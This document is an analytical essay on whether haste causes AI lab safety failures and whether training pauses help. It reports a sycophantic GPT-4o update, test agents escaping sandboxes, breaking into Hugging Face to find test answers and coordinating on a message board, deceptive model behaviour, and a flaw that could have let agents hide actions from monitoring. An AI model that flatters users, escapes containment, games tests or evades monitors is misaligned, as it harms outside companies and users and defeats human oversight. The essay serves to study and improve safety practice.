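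Safety tests can still stop a launch. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The testers therefore had enough time to find at least one serious problem, and managers acted on it.

The number of days of testing before release has also become a poorer measure of safety, because models can now do damage inside a laboratory before the final tests begin. Six months of testing before release would not prevent an accident in the first week of those six months. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that models in internal use "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

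### An update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the release.

The company had run several checks before the launch. Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour looked good. Safety tests mostly covered harm a malicious user could do. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to it, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

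No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable test results against a few people's unease, and chose to launch. The company now calls this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was obvious. Staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

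Running the same tests for longer would probably not have caught the problem. OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so its results shared the bias that OpenAI needed to detect, and another month would have produced more of the same misleading evidence.

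Extra time would have helped if someone had used it to find out why the expert testers were uneasy. Somewhat like the engineers who wanted photographs of Columbia's wing, the testers suspected a problem but did not have the measurement that would have persuaded their managers.

OpenAI's account explains the failure well enough without mentioning a deadline or a rival, though a company might prefer to leave such things out. Waiting would also have done little harm, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and an improvement that missed one could have gone into the next.

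After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to its expert testers. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and planned to offer volunteers an early trial in some cases. None of these changes sets a minimum testing time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, without many of the safeguards used in its public products, in "sandboxes", isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for the answers to their test.

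Staff had seen warning signs for weeks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
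| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared service that supplied software | Took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

By 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

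OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts that anyone needed the test results by a certain date. It names four causes, none of which is haste: the models' own behaviour, missing safeguards in internal tests, unknown flaws in the software and poor escalation of early warnings. When staff restarted the tests on 7 July, they had known for two days that agents had taken over a shared system, but they did not yet understand what the message board was for. The restart looks hasty in hindsight, but people who believed they had fixed an ordinary security hole would have restarted the tests even without a deadline.

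Haste might have mattered most in the missing safeguards. OpenAI removed the filters that block hacking to measure the models' full ability, which is a good reason. It is a weaker reason for not monitoring the models' written reasoning, since a monitor can raise an alarm without affecting the score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although it had improved that system using lessons from the incident.

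The published accounts do not establish why nobody had extended the monitoring to these tests. Possible reasons include a lack of time, the cost, and confidence that the sandbox would hold.

The documents contain much more information about pressure on the agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The situation resembles the experiments of Sehwag and colleagues, in which the permitted tool always failed and many agents eventually used the forbidden one.

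One agent paused because the intrusion seemed unauthorised, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute time limit. The message also appeared to give permission, so this incident doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. In their programming experiments, Ozer and Nti also found that instructions mattered far more than pressure.

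OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, but they were not in a position to judge its schedule. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at the company studying what the models had done and why. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists among the main findings of OpenAI's report.

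The board that investigated Columbia, by contrast, had NASA's internal schedule charts, which showed that no slack remained. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. The investigators would also need launch plans, staffing records and internal messages to learn whether haste contributed.

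### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI began publishing other cases of misbehaving agents on 16 September 2026, when it released six and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, some involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The company rated two of the October cases as critical, but had not found or disclosed them until months after they happened.

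Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. This might mean that spring was particularly rushed, but it might equally reflect which records OpenAI has searched so far, or the behaviour of the new models it was training in those months.

Discovering incidents late is expensive, whatever the cause. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for further incidents. At that rate, a month of searching costs over $15 million. The incidents also led OpenAI to pause some of its training. If the company saved any time by monitoring its tests less closely, it has probably lost more since.

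Anthropic had a similar problem when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests that it ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Gioino quotes Chan as suggesting that insufficient "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, was "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, though Chan did not say which ones. A laboratory may do too little red teaming because it is rushed or because it does not expect trouble.

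Inferring haste from a mistake is risky. For example, engineers who want to penalise a model for gaming its tasks might accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model might then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts rather than to stop taking them.

An engineer could easily apply a penalty to the wrong text, whether rushed or not. Suppose half of all training runs are rushed, and this accident happens in 6 per cent of the rushed runs and 4 per cent of the others. Rushing then raises the risk by half, but two in five of the accidents still happen in runs that were not rushed. Nobody has measured the real rates, so one such accident would be weak evidence that a team was short of time. The same applies to each of OpenAI's 19 cases.

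### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson is one of the few insiders to have linked such failures directly to the pace of work. He resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there. He had helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

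Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, he said that this approach by its nature "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable, and gave the breach of Hugging Face as an example.

Total harm won't necessarily grow, because better safeguards could make failures rarer. Suppose one generation of models causes ten failures a year, each doing one unit of harm. If the next generation causes five failures that each do three units, total harm rises from 10 to 15. If it causes only two such failures, total harm falls to 6. Robinson's argument is strongest for irreversible failures, since one of those could outweigh many small improvements.

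He also said the pace kept him and his colleagues so busy that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. This resembles Repenning's account of firefighting, in which the next launch takes up the time people need to prevent later problems. It also suggests that a longer test before each launch would not be enough, because the same people would still have no time between launches.

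Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought much of the pressure to be careful would have to come from outside the company.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft are safe partly because investigators have studied a century of crashes, so aviation also learned by trial and error. Engineers now understand how a wing can fail much better than anyone understands how a new AI model can fail. The 737 MAX also shows that competition can weaken checks even in an industry with strict rules.

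Layers of protection are useful even when nobody can predict the fault. If each of three independent safeguards fails one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. OpenAI recommends overlapping and independent controls in its technical report, so it largely agrees with Robinson on this point. They disagree about whether the company can build those layers while it keeps releasing more capable models.

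Robinson saw many launches from the inside, and he had little to gain from exaggerating a problem that his own safety reports were supposed to address. But by the time he wrote the essay, he had already decided that the company was going wrong, and the published extracts do not identify a particular test that OpenAI cut short.

### The case for releasing early

The best argument for iterative deployment is that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of real use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and testing for ten times as long would raise that to only about 10 per cent. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the model will give such an answer about 100 times on the first day.

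The sycophantic update partly supports OpenAI's position. A small trial and a full set of automated tests missed the problem, which became obvious after two days of general use. OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use would help it find subtle faults. It could also reverse the update because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. The episode lasted about five days.

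OpenAI has argued since 2023 that gradual releases also give society time to adapt. People learn what the systems can do, and governments can write rules for real products. If a company worked in private for five years and then released a far more powerful system, its first mistakes might be much worse. Holding models back is not always safer, either. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran without protections that paying customers get by default.

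OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Robinson in reply that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. He said OpenAI was tightening security where it trains and tests models, training models to do a task responsibly as well as finish it, working more with outside evaluators, and introducing monitoring that would catch bad behaviour earlier. The decisions to pause training and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are consistent with this reply, though both came after the breach.

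How well the argument works depends on what kind of failure is likely. Releasing a chatbot and then correcting its tone seems a reasonable way to learn, even if about 100 people a day have a bad conversation. A breach of another company's systems is different because, as with a rocket test, the people running the trial need to notice the failure quickly and keep it from harming outsiders. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to stop them, and they harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

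A company could release a new model early without hurrying by giving it to 1 per cent of its users for a month. It could learn a good deal about rare faults while exposing far fewer people to them. But as with any other delay in a race, a rival might release its own model to everybody in the meantime.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly all this evidence comes from people with a stake in the argument. Employees who think the pace is fine have little reason to resign in public or call a newspaper. Companies know much more, but they choose which incidents to describe and which causes to mention. Companies and the employees who speak out disagree mostly about why the failures happened. They agree on some important facts, such as the missing safeguards and the warnings that nobody followed up, and these are fairly secure.

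There is also no comparison group, because no laboratory builds equally capable models without time pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents escape during tests, but the two companies are competing with each other, so the escapes could have come from that shared pressure or from a shared technical problem.

A company could use its own records to roughly compare the time spent testing before each launch with the number of serious faults that appeared afterward. Twelve launches, the number Robinson covered, would be too few. Even if serious faults followed five of six launches with short tests and two of six with long ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Counting minor incidents would give a larger sample, but the count would also depend on how hard the company looked for them.

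The outside research group METR has documented 44 incidents from several companies, according to The Decoder, including cases in which agents escaped from a test environment, fabricated results or did something their users had not wanted. To measure the effect of haste, researchers would also need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how much time developers had to test the agents.

The quality of the tests matters as well as their length. Gioino reports that Chan said the evaluations companies publish before a release may not have represented how people actually used the models. Robinson also complained that the industry has only coarse ways of measuring whether a model shares human values. If poor methods are the main problem, a few more weeks of testing before each launch would achieve little, and safety researchers would need time to develop better methods.

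## How AI laboratories weigh delay against speed

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work that would have made their models more capable. Leaders of both companies want the whole industry to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The delays are the closest the industry has come to testing this approach, although most lasted only weeks and each company set its own terms.

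### The delays of 2026

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed development of Astra, an upcoming model | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Until safeguards were ready |
| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
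| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was deceptive and went beyond its instructions | No new date |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned from huge quantities of text practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks, while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

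OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of a rule it had written more than a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level, even if the company does not plan to release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

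OpenAI spent the time in August mainly rebuilding its research computers. It put stronger barriers around programs written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that agents might attack. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at each step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated checks. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. For the most serious alarms, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

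OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it watches, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and running the model takes up nearly all of them, work that used to take ten weeks will take 12. That delay would be as long as the one caused by the August pause, and it would recur on every later run. A company can avoid the delay by buying more chips.

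The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI had said that it would resume only once it was confident in its added safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

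During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI probably found the cancellation easier to accept because it had other new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

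Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the alignment of the next model and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

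Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the state of the art and using that model in research to make later models more capable.

### Why safety work might need more time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for pacing in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why he had become more worried. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the breach of Hugging Face had shown him how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had set. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The essay's case for urgency depends heavily on this forecast.

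Faster progress is a problem for safety only if safety work speeds up less. Suppose dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them are both 12 months away. AI doubles the speed of capability research, so the dangerous capabilities arrive in six months. It also doubles the speed of half the safety work, cutting that half from six months to three. The other half still takes six months because it depends on things AI can't hurry, such as negotiating with outside testers or watching how people use a system over time. The safeguards therefore arrive after nine months, three months later than the capabilities.

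OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and hopes that safeguards will then keep pace with capabilities. If they do, a delay would be less useful, and a laboratory might make faster progress on safety by finishing the next model first. But people would have to trust the models doing the work, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was deceptive.

On Amodei's view, the best time to slow AI development is after models show the faults that researchers want to understand but before those faults can cause a catastrophe. Amodei doubts that the pause campaigners called for in 2023 would have helped, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to study. Amodei compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults,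 and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### Why companies prefer short delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely.

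A company also has little time to spare. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. President Trump has made a similar argument for the whole country, telling reporters in September that the United States was well ahead of China and was not going to be "putting on brakes".

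Losing the lead matters for safety if the rival is less careful. Futurism describes Anthropic's worry that if it stopped alone, its safety research would become outdated as others built more powerful systems. A small calculation shows how much this argument depends on the difference between the companies. Suppose a careful company has an 80 per cent chance of building very powerful AI safely and its rival has a 60 per cent chance, figures similar to those a commenter on StanislavKrym's post used. If each is equally likely to finish first, the chance of a safe outcome is

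(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%

Now suppose that a delay lowers the careful company's chance of finishing first to 40 per cent, and raises its chance of building the AI safely to s. The delay makes a safe outcome more likely only if

(0.4 × s) + (0.6 × 0.6) > 70%, or s > 85%

The delay therefore has to improve safety by more than five percentage points to make up for the lost lead. If the rival is equally careful, or slows down by the same amount, any improvement is enough. The case for keeping up with rivals depends on the company being more careful than they are, and each company can easily believe that it is.

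Amodei also argues that a leading company can make its rivals more careful, through what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that being ahead encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that by Amodei's account, a company can set a good example from second place, though with less influence.

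Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a long delay, much as they do when regulators are slow to approve a drug that works. The number of deaths depends on how much later the cures arrive, though, and starting one training run six weeks later would not necessarily delay them by six weeks.

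### The case for many years

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay and the later run starts from a better position. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long the delay postpones these capabilities.

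Waiting periods do better in the same model, because they keep the newest AI out of the research that produces its successor.

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

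These estimates are medians and are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer period also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has promised only to try the shorter period as an experiment, and only for models that advance the state of the art.

Lifland's three-day estimate measures only one of the things Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company secures its computers before the next model exists, thieves have less chance to steal that model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon. The estimate counts more against the idea that the delay gives alignment researchers much more time before those capabilities arrive, since it implies they gain less than a week.

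Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

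The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how hard alignment is. If careful engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe, an extra year could be decisive and six weeks could be useful. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory and thinks it works for most problems with today's systems. If the main obstacle is a scientific problem nobody knows how to solve, a year may achieve little. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with help from other AIs. Nobody has measured the time required, so both positions are judgements.

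They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires someone to judge whether the safety work is good enough, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. A cap on computing power avoids that judgement, but it also slows research that would have been harmless.

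### What employees fear

Many people inside the laboratories doubt that their leaders will wait long enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports debates inside the two companies, as described by more than two dozen people. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

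An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, citing the delay to pretraining.

Two dozen people are too few to represent companies of this size, and those who worry most are probably the most willing to speak. But the fear does not depend on executives being insincere, because a chief executive can want every company to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. According to The AI Daily Brief, over 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Anthropic also began trading on the stock market in November, which may make a costly delay harder to justify to its investors.

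The companies' formal rules don't remove the worry either. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards for powerful models, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI's leaders reportedly chose the date of GPT-4o's 2024 launch before the safety tests, which shows why employees might want someone else to have the final say. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side.

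### When a delay makes AI safer

A pause in training can help by stopping a dangerous activity while a fault is uncorrected, and by giving people time to find and correct faults. The first benefit requires no extra safety work but ends when training resumes, so any lasting improvement has to come from what people do during the pause.

OpenAI's two pauses provide a rough test of whether pausing improves safety. In August, the company began introducing controls designed to prevent a model from reaching the internet through any single break-in. About a month later, a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The August work may have helped, because OpenAI said it contained the September incident,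 whereas its agents had broken into another company in July. OpenAI had only started to apply the new controls by 18 August, so the two-week pause may have been too short to finish them.

The September pause produced more visible results. OpenAI used agents to attack its own defences, and they found real flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. However, a laboratory can run such tests while training continues elsewhere. The pause reduced the danger during the work and probably made it a higher priority, but the testing could have started months earlier.

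At Anthropic, reassigning staff to alignment research may matter more than delaying pretraining. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 years of one person's work. If they stay for a year, they do 100 years' worth, whenever pretraining begins. They will need time to learn the new work, and some of the experienced alignment researchers will have to teach them, so the first six weeks may be the least productive. Sending them all back in January would therefore be a poor use of the delay. In early September, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who similarly welcomed the temporary slowdowns but wanted companies to use the time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

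A delay also helps less if rivals don't slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each lost several weeks in the same autumn, so neither may have gained much on the other, but this was a coincidence that companies can't count on happening again. Adler wants pacing that is predictable and applies to all the leading companies. Amodei agrees that the companies should coordinate, but notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interpret an earlier Anthropic proposal as requiring both the United States and China to take part. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, each firm slows down at intermediate levels of risk only if it expects the other to do so.

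The end of a delay can itself become a deadline. If Anthropic's security work needs ten weeks and pretraining must start after six, the staff will be under time pressure again, and they may be less willing to ask for a second delay than for the first. Boeing's Starliner engineers worked in this position for years, always a short time from a launch that kept being postponed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone pretraining further if necessary. OpenAI set no end date for its September pause and instead tied resumption to being "confident" in its safeguards. This is safer in principle, although "confident" is a vague standard for people who are eager to resume.

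The 14-day waiting period guarantees a minimum amount of time, which a vague standard does not, but it ends whether or not the tests are finished. Drug reviewers had a similar deadline, and their approvals bunched just before it. A company could combine a waiting period with a standard by waiting at least 14 days, and longer if the model had not yet passed tests chosen beforehand.

### What outsiders can check

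Outsiders can easily see whether a company releases a model, and they can also check some of the repairs. Brotli's maintainers have published new versions and a record of the flaw, so anyone can confirm that OpenAI's testers found a real problem.

They can see much less of what happens before a release. Even the length of the September pause is uncertain. It lasted 11 days if it began on 20 September, but Condon's report for the Associated Press dates the decision to the 25th, which would make it six days. OpenAI did not say when its two-week August pause began.

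Anthropic's delay is harder to verify, because the company had not published the November date before it announced the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had already said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI was not "a genuine call to slow down". If the delay was real, it is some evidence against that view.

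Written reports don't solve this problem. Amodei admits that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages and that the company still chooses what to leave out (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

Given such access in a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when Reuters reported the findings in October. Evaluators therefore also need to be able to return and check the repairs.

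To check a delay, evaluators would also need the original training schedule, records of how the chips were used during the delay, and a list of the safety work the company planned to finish. If they received that list before the delay began, they could compare it with the work completed by the time training resumed. They could also see whether the company moved the restart date or shortened the list when the work took longer than expected.
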